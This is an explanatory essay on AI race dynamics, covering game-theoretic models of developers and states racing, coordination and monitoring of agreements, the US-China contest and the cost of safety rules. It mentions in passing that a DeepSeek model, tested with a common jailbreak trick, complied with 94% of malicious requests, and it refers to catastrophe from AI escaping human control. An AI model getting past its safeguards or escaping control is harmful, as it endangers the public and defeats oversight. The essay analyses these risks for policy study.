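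- **Shared hazard.** Suppose a month's delay by all three developers would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by V percent. If only one of them waits, only one of three dangerous projects becomes safer, and the chance rises by a third of V.

A developer acting alone therefore waits only if a third of V is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three developers wait together. Their chances of winning stay the same and all three projects become safer, so a month's delay is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25%, while a developer acting alone needs V to be 33 times as large.

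With N developers, the racing threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the total value, and κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. If N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the first term, from discounting and shared hazard, adds 0.75 percentage points to the threshold, and the second, from the contest, adds 7.5.

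The table gives the results when developers compete, when they choose a common rule, and when Gan removes either the contest or the sharing of hazard.

| | V needed for a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest remains, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
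| Hazard remains shared, but speed wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the bottom row is extreme, in that developers almost stop capability research. They still reach the end in under six years because the model assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the end by at most a year, its best result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

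The common rule also maximizes the developers' joint profits without counting harm to anyone else, so a rule chosen for the public's benefit might well be stricter.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

How much of the extra risk comes from the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer first counts all the hazard it creates, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders.

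The order in which the two forces are considered matters because each strengthens the other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private benefit of speed, including a better chance of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. Making the developer count the whole hazard therefore also weakens the effect of the contest.

The 18 months and the 75% are judgements that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50% of computing spent on research are also assumptions. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend exactly that 50%. The model starts from an 18-month race and a 75% risk, and calculates how strong the contest would have to be and what a common rule would change. It doesn't predict that competition leads to an 18-month takeoff.

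The contest matters less when the estimated danger is lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, and the contest accounts for 44% of that difference on average. If racing carries a chance below about 12%, discounting and shared hazard alone would make developers race at least as fast as Gan assumes. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe, but unlike the model's figures, these aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

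The case for delay also depends on how much safety researchers learn in the extra time. In the model, a year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If they learned nothing, delay would only lengthen everyone's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a shared rule would not slow development. Someone who thinks safety research advances mainly by studying more capable models could accept the model's algebra and still reject the case for delay.

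A smaller prize would slow the race. If the prize were a quarter of the value at stake instead of half, racing developers would use about 8% of their computing for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a policy that could have this effect. Companies would promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, which would narrow the gap between winning and losing. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, lower enmity makes the race safer for much the same reason.

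### Audits without a speed limit

The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan models a strong version of such audits by requiring every developer to use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5%. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if developers did not also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. With the same safety requirement and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1%.

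When safety work improves, developers speed up because a month's delay prevents less harm and no longer justifies falling behind. In another version, safety research becomes 25% more productive. That would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but they go faster, so the risk falls only to 66%.

Cutting the risk by 21 percentage points would still be a great achievement. The calculation also leaves out some benefits of audits, such as the chance that an auditor finds a particular model dangerous and persuades the company's board to withhold it. But it does show why audits and limits on speed are poor substitutes for each other, since developers can offset part of the safety gain from audits by moving faster.

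### When one developer slows down

Suppose one of the three developers voluntarily cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the level set by the common rule. Its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. The careful developer gives up most of its chance of winning, while its two rivals continue their dangerous projects.

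Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. According to UChicago Harris, their model implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. The difference depends partly on how much a developer can earn without winning. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps whether it wins or loses, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so rivals don't respond to a small step by one developer and slow down only if the step is large.

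In Gan's model, the risk also rises with the number of developers. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers instead of three, and 81% with four. These figures assume that adding a developer changes only how hard each one races. If each extra project also brings its own danger, each developer may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about crowded markets, but they find that giving each firm more money or computing power can make catastrophe less likely when there are few firms, because they spend some of it on safety. The extra resources make catastrophe more likely when there are many firms. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers.

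In theory, openness could replace a common rule. If every developer immediately published each discovery about making AI more capable, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The fact that they share the danger would also stop distorting their decisions. In a private race among three developers, one that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but counts only a third of the added danger. If the three share all their discoveries, each one's research brings the finish forward by only a third as much, so its benefit also falls to a third. Each would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

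In practice, developers share much less than this. Those who release open-weight models do so after a delay, which preserves some of their lead, and they keep much of their research private. The theoretical model also leaves out foreign competitors, who have access to published discoveries. It covers only catastrophes caused by a loss of control over AI, so it omits the danger that criminals or terrorists would use what developers publish.

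### Slowing down without a law

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and examines why coordination is so hard.

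In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, each developer makes one choice and sticks to it. A promise to go slowly fails because anyone who breaks it gains and nobody can respond. Real companies watch each other and can change speed, so if one breaks a promise, its rivals may soon do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when the threat of this response is enough to keep two firms at a safe pace.

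An example with invented numbers shows how the result works. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 2% a month, and its rival's progress lowers them by 1%. Safety research advances half as fast as AI can, and going faster than safety research brings a constant monthly risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If both firms race, their profits grow by 1% a month until a disaster happens. If both slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 0.5% a month with no risk of disaster.

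If that risk is below 0.5% a month, both firms prefer to race because the extra growth outweighs the danger for them. Racing might still be bad for the public, but no promise between the firms not to race would last.

If the risk is between 0.5% and 1%, both firms would rather slow down together. But a firm that slows while its rival races gives up 1% a month in profit growth, which is more than the risk it avoids. Either racing or a slower pace can therefore last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms can keep to a safe pace if each believes that breaking its promise to do so would restart the race.

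If the risk is above 1%, the leading firm gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing, at least until the rival catches up. Constant racing is then no longer in both firms' interest.

An agreement could do the most good in the middle range, where whether it holds depends on how quickly a firm would notice its rival cheating. If a firm could hide its internal progress for six months, it could work at full speed while its rival kept to half speed, and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival found out. The longer a firm could hide its cheating, the more tempting it would be to cheat, and beyond a certain delay the agreement would no longer hold. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside each company, such as staff from the research group METR, could help by revealing progress before release.

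Trust matters as well as speed of detection. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that the other might be the kind that never stops. If both are suspicious enough, they race until a disaster happens. With moderate trust, they might either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms will probably stop.

Better monitoring can make this problem worse at first. Each firm would prefer to stop only after it has seen the other stop. The sooner a firm can detect that the other has stopped, the less it loses by waiting, so an improvement in monitoring can lead both firms to wait when they would otherwise have stopped immediately. If monitoring improves further, each firm can count on the other to respond quickly, and stopping immediately becomes worthwhile again.

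These results seem to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the situations differ in what competitors learn and whether they can act on it. In a race with a single decision, a team that learns a rival is close behind knows how much safety to give up. When firms can respond to each other over time, a firm that learns its rival has kept a promise has a reason to keep its own. An inspector inside an AI company could discover both how advanced its systems are and whether it is respecting an agreed limit. If these theoretical models are right, competitors need to know whether others are complying, but knowing exactly how they rank could give them a reason to cut back on safety.

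## Why governments want their country to be first

Governments have reasons beyond their companies' profits to want the lead in AI. How much danger a government will accept to get that lead depends on how bad it thinks coming second would be.

In ordinary economic rivalry, a country can do well in second place. If American companies build the best AI, Chinese companies can buy it, copy it or compete on price, and both countries may grow richer. Losing would be far worse if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The paper reserves the word "race" for a contest with this prize. People don't usually speak of a "GDP race", because growth has no end point and a country that falls behind can catch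 up later.

A security dilemma can arise even if neither country wants to dominate anyone, because arming for protection can look like a threat. RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the problem is worst when states can't tell defensive abilities from offensive ones. AI abilities often serve both purposes. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes how the makers of the Firefox browser used the company's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same ability to break in. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues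 point out, so each government has to guess how far ahead the other is.

### The case for racing

The case for putting speed first rests on four premises. Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, argues for most of them in detail.

The first reason is that governments expect AI to decide military and economic power. Anthropic expects AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028. Such systems would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so the country that leads in AI would also lead in many other fields. A military could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years", and China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. American politicians of both parties share this view of AI's importance. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, warned that "if America falls behind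 China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson).

The second premise is that a country can keep its lead. Anthropic bases this on the American advantage in chips, citing an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. A developer with more computing power can run more experiments, find better algorithms and, increasingly, use AI to help develop the next model. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres and curbed distillation.

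Third, China is racing too. It has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded developers so close to the frontier. If the United States slowed down and China did not, China would take the lead. Vice President JD Vance has said that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The last premise is that the rival's victory would be worse than the added risk. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and AI could remove that limit on their power. Anthropic also argues that developers in China take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious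 requests, compared with 8% for American models. So someone who mainly fears an AI disaster could still want America to lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to make its systems safe.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth concluded that in military AI "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

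### When racing pays

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the scores below to represent the view of people who favour racing. The first state's score is listed first, and only the ranking of the scores matters.

| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First state races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

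If the second state holds back, the first scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second state races, the first scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for the second state, so both race and score 2, though each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Trust alone can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

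Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because AI built in a hurry is dangerous even for the winner. Each state then prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who doubts that the others will stay leaves to chase a hare.

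A third game, chicken, arises if a race between both states is so dangerous that losing would be better.

| Each state's ranking, best outcome first | Its best choice |
|---|---|
| Race alone; both hold back; both race; hold back alone | Race, whatever the rival does (prisoner's dilemma) |
| Both hold back; race alone; both race; hold back alone | Do what the rival does (stag hunt) |
| Race alone; both hold back; hold back alone; both race | Do the opposite of the rival (chicken) |

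Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people who favour racing score the outcomes wrongly. They lower the score for a two-sided race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because it might not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But under their revised scores, a state still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains if its rival races. To show that the situation is a stag hunt, they would have to show that racing alone is worse for a state than mutual restraint. They do suggest that the true scores could be less favourable to racing than their revised ones, since human extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination.

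Abraham and colleagues work out what the ranking depends on. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a normal pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One country will build AGI first and receive A, and the other will receive B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

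A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is worth 20. If the gain is worth more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is worth less, they are in a stag hunt.

| | Added danger costs 10 | Added danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
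| Only one races | 70 for the racer, 30 for the other | 50 for the racer, 10 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 30 each |

The gap between winning and losing drives the race. If AI made countries A and B richer by the same amount, neither would have any more reason to hurry. A decisive strategic advantage widens the gap. In the RAND model, the loser still gains something, but a country that expected to be dominated might put the value of defeat at −100. Racing alone would then be worth 50 to it instead of 20, and it would race even if the danger subtracted 30. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the extreme case a "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's victory more.

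Even in a stag hunt, a country has to be fairly sure that its rival will hold back too. If the harm from the danger is 30, holding back is the better choice only if the country thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the harm is 60, a chance above one-third is enough. A shared belief that the danger is great can therefore make up for some lack of trust.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with a fixed chance in each round that AGI arrives. Until then, both earn returns from ordinary AI. Suppose the danger lowers a country's payoff by 10 and each country sticks to one pace. With a 10% chance of AGI arriving in any round, mutual restraint can last if it earns each country about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. With a 50% chance, the difference has to be 10. The same two countries might therefore cooperate while AGI seems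 distant and fail to once it seems close. The threat of renewed racing can help them cooperate, as it can help firms, if each can detect cheating.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a second racer adds no danger, which is why a country in the model should always race if its rival does. But either country's project could produce an uncontrollable system. With the numbers above, if the second project increased the loss from the danger by more than 20, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change.

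### Whether AI would bring domination

The first premise is strongest if a small lead in AI can overturn the military balance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it can. They suggest thinking of AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on factories building large numbers of weapons such as drones. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so a cyberattack could not easily disable them. Others worry that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government with this worry might be quicker to fire in a crisis, even if AI could not actually find them.

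Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, challenges the claim about weeks in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has studied more than ten technologies with wide uses, such as electricity, and found that each took a long time to spread through economies. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product entirely with AI-written code spent their Fridays for a time cleaning up "AI slop". An army would have far more to reorganize. Ding also thinks China is worse than the United States at putting inventions to use. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at about half the American rate.

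A reader of Ding's newsletter replied that Ding hardly considers AI that rapidly improves itself, which might spread faster than electricity did. Cyberattackers can also adopt AI quickly, because they can use a new model without building a factory or retraining an army. As an example, Anthropic considers what would have happened if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first. Ding accepts that Chinese rules might have required the company to tell the government about the flaws it found, but he isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

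Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of winning an AI race. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race, but AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing. They argue that a country could secure a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, crippling its rival's research or threatening its rival into permanent submission, and that officials who mean this should say so.

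Anthropic also describes a continuing contest, with no finish line, over the best models, their use at home, their sale abroad and political stability. This view answers the objection but weakens the case for taking extreme risks. If the contest continues, a country that is behind in 2028 may recover by 2032, and the gap between A and B is smaller than it would be if one country came to dominate the other. A temporary lead could still do lasting damage, for instance if a state used it to plant hidden access in its rival's power grid. A government can reasonably sacrifice a lot to prevent that, but less than it would to avoid being conquered.

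### Keeping a lead

Rivals can catch up by imitation and distillation, and governments can also steal a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level can withstand the best-equipped state attackers. AI companies are generally at level two or three. A leader that cuts back on security to move faster may therefore let a rival obtain the results of its research.

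A state about to lose the race could also attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed making that threat a policy, which they call mutually assured AI malfunction. Each power would warn that it would sabotage any project close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, first covertly and if necessary with missiles, so nobody would gain by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence might delay progress but could not stop it for good, because better algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. A mistaken guess about what a data centre contained could also start a nuclear war.

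Some of these objections do not defeat Anthropic's argument, because chips are harder to copy than models and a thief still needs computers to run and improve a stolen model. Ding replies that export controls may push China to build its own chip industry sooner, which would matter a great deal if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power. Anthropic answers that China began spending heavily on chips years before the controls and is still far behind.

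Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide racing into two policies: avoiding rules that slow one's own developers, and slowing the rival. A government can adopt the second without the first. Anthropic's paper recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports. None of these requires weaker safety rules at home, so someone could accept everything Anthropic writes about China and still oppose weakening them. The Action Plan, by contrast, uses the race as a reason to cut "red tape", and Senator Ted Cruz has said that the way to beat China is not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

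### What China is aiming at

Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many people in the AI industry who defended American strategy to him first admitted they were not experts on China.

Several people who study China think its government wants something else. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials are intent on spreading AI through every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Osaji (2026) writes in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that the Chinese government prioritizes cheap, open-weight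 models it can export, because it recognizes that the country with the most powerful model may not become the dominant AI power.

This evidence doesn't show that China is harmless, because a country can gain influence by supplying the world's AI even if its models are second best. Anthropic's less favourable scenario for 2028 describes this outcome. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China, including one to bring AI into national security organizations and another to shape the world's AI technology. But safety tests on the most advanced models would affect the outcome less in a contest over price and adoption than in a race to AGI.

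China's aims may also reflect its limited resources. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choice of other goals partly to constraints on the industry and partly to government policy. With more chips, these developers might pursue more ambitious goals.

*China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. By November, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory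 journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down.

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was still little public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organizations linked to the United States "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of such a race. Some of them profit from it. Alexandr Wang, then at the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won several defence contracts (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

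Talk of a race can start one. If Washington announces that it intends to dominate AI, Chinese officials have a reason to speed up, and Americans can then cite this as proof that the race is real. Arbel and Tokson say that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma in this way. Those who favour racing reply that secret programmes leave little public evidence, so a government that waited for proof might get it too late. This is a serious argument for watching China closely and keeping the ability to respond, but a weaker one for giving up on restraint beforehand, because China's current actions don't show what it would do if the United States offered to slow down too.

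### The price of winning

Whether racing is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the chance of a rival's victory, how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe, and how bad each outcome would be. Nobody can measure any of these well. Suppose that racing reduces the chance of Chinese domination by 20 percentage points but raises the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by five. Racing is then worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be less than four times as bad as Chinese domination. A person who thinks AI might kill everyone will reach a different answer from one who thinks the worst likely accident is a large cyberattack, even if they agree about China.

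Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people who favour racing underestimate how much it adds to the risk because they think mainly of AI that disobeys its makers. An obedient system could still help a malicious group seize power. A country that feared defeat could start a war, and people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they lost control. Making AI obedient solves none of these problems by itself. Laws and treaties might help, but they take time to negotiate.

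Supporters of racing argue that a slower pace would also delay safety research, which depends partly on studying the newest models. But much of that research involves testing whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a government that believes it cannot stop development.

Aschenbrenner's answer was for the United States to get far enough ahead to be able to stop. The model of Armstrong and colleagues offers some support, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues question whether China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and whether the American government would care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also give a would-be dictator in the United States the means of control that Aschenbrenner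 feared China would gain.

Anthropic argues more modestly that a close race makes companies and governments reluctant to take precautions. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and he notes that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

A national lead also does not reduce competition among the country's own developers. Even if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all two years ahead of China, they would still be only months or weeks apart. To use that lead as time for safety work, the United States would need a common rule for its developers.

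## Would safety rules cost a country its lead?

Fear of China has become the main argument against AI regulation in Washington, according to *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026). In June 2026, David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that an "FDA for AI" could make it lose the race, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). The FDA is the American agency that has to approve new drugs before companies can sell them. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Sacks said other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down", according to *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026).

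Suppose the American lead is L months, and a rule delays American developers by D months and Chinese developers by C months. The remaining lead is L − D + C. Sacks treats L as small, D as large and C as zero. China takes the lead only if D is greater than L + C. A smaller delay leaves the United States ahead by less, which may still be a real loss.

### How long the lead is

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own test results suggested a gap of two months.

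The two figures differ mainly because DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam, estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. A model's chance of solving a task is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI uses these estimates to compare the abilities of Chinese and American models over time. On its published scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

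Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. Axios concluded in its headline that *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month gap. The article put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

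Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never became able to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations still put China six to eight months behind.

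Estimates of the American lead would still differ somewhat even if everyone used the same tests. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, developers release models in jumps, so the estimate depends on whether one counts from the American model just above the Chinese one, from the one just below, or from a smooth line through them all. Percentages are even harder to interpret, because one can't tell from a difference in scores how long it would take to close. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

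By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Sacks's estimate has grown too. In June 2025 he said China was perhaps three to six months behind, and he gave the same warning about regulation (Alper 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*).

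The United States has a larger lead in computing power than in models. It has about 75% of the world's most advanced AI computing power and China has 15%, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a ratio of five to one. Other estimates put the ratio at ten to one. For models, Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is reasonable given the evidence, and the calculations below use it.

### What each kind of rule costs

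Even opponents of regulation accept some rules. Senator Ted Cruz, who said he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones, is working on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, according to Phillips.

The cheapest rules to follow require companies to publish information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make the largest developers disclose their safety policies, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. A company needs lawyers and some staff time to comply, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone's permission.

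In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much safety testing would add to the cost of training a model. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him the true figure was closer to 1%, because of added complexity, staff and delay. He guessed that outside audits and a system for tracking chips' locations might add another 1%.

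Alexander thinks having ten times as much computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If safety rules raise the cost of training by 2%, American developers can afford about 2% less of it, and a tenfold advantage falls to about 9.8. Since each tenfold increase is worth one to two years, the loss is log(1.02)/log(10), or 0.86%, of that time, which is three to six days. If the rules instead add 10%, five times Alexander's estimate, the loss is two to four weeks.

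A rule that delays release sets a country back more. Sacks has described a 30-day review period for advanced models, aimed particularly at cyber risks, according to Fox's *David Sacks warns overregulation could cost US the AI race to China*. If the developer can use the model internally and start on the next one during the review, every release comes a month late, but the delays don't accumulate. If it has to stop work until the review ends, it loses another month with each generation of models.

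The length of the review matters just as much. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months. A review that long would use up the whole American lead in public models, so a rule like the one in Sacks's comparison could put China ahead.

A limit on the pace of development would reduce a country's lead more than other safety rules would. If American developers went at half speed and Chinese developers didn't slow down, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone in 12 to 18 months.

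| Rule | Direct effect | What happens to a lead of six to nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety policies | Some staff time | Almost no change |
| Testing and audits | Training costs 2% more | Shrinks by three to six days |
| 30-day review while research continues | Each release comes a month late | Falls to five to eight months |
| 30-day review while research stops | A month lost per generation | Gone after six to nine generations |
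| Development at half speed | Half a month lost every month | Gone after 12 to 18 months |

Every row assumes that the rule doesn't slow China at all. The estimates for testing come from one blogger's rough arithmetic, but the order of the rows would stay the same even if they were several times too low.

### The advantage in chips

Alexander's main point is that selling chips to China threatens the American lead far more than safety rules do. He cites calculations by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that allowing such sales could reduce the American advantage in new computing power from between tenfold and thirtyfold to about twofold. By his own conversion, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months, about 80 times the effect of a 2% rise in training costs. Yet some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support the sales, and Alexander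 names Sacks as one of them.

Alexander does think some regulation could help China. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required institutions that use AI for important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. Such a rule burdens schools, hospitals and small businesses, and may discourage them from using AI at all. Because China is concentrating on putting AI to use, he worries more about rules for users than about safety tests for a few rich developers.

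Alexander's argument implied that a tenfold advantage in chips would put American models one to two years ahead, but most estimates of the gap are well under a year. Chips therefore seem to provide a smaller lead than he thought. This helps his case on testing, because if ten times the computing power provides a lead of only seven and a half months, a 2% cost shortens it by about two days.

A more serious problem is that the debate has moved to more burdensome rules. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests, and Sacks was attacking the idea of requiring approval before release. Alexander's figure of 1% to 2% doesn't include a long review or a limit on speed. Alexander and Sacks can both be right, because they are mostly talking about different rules.

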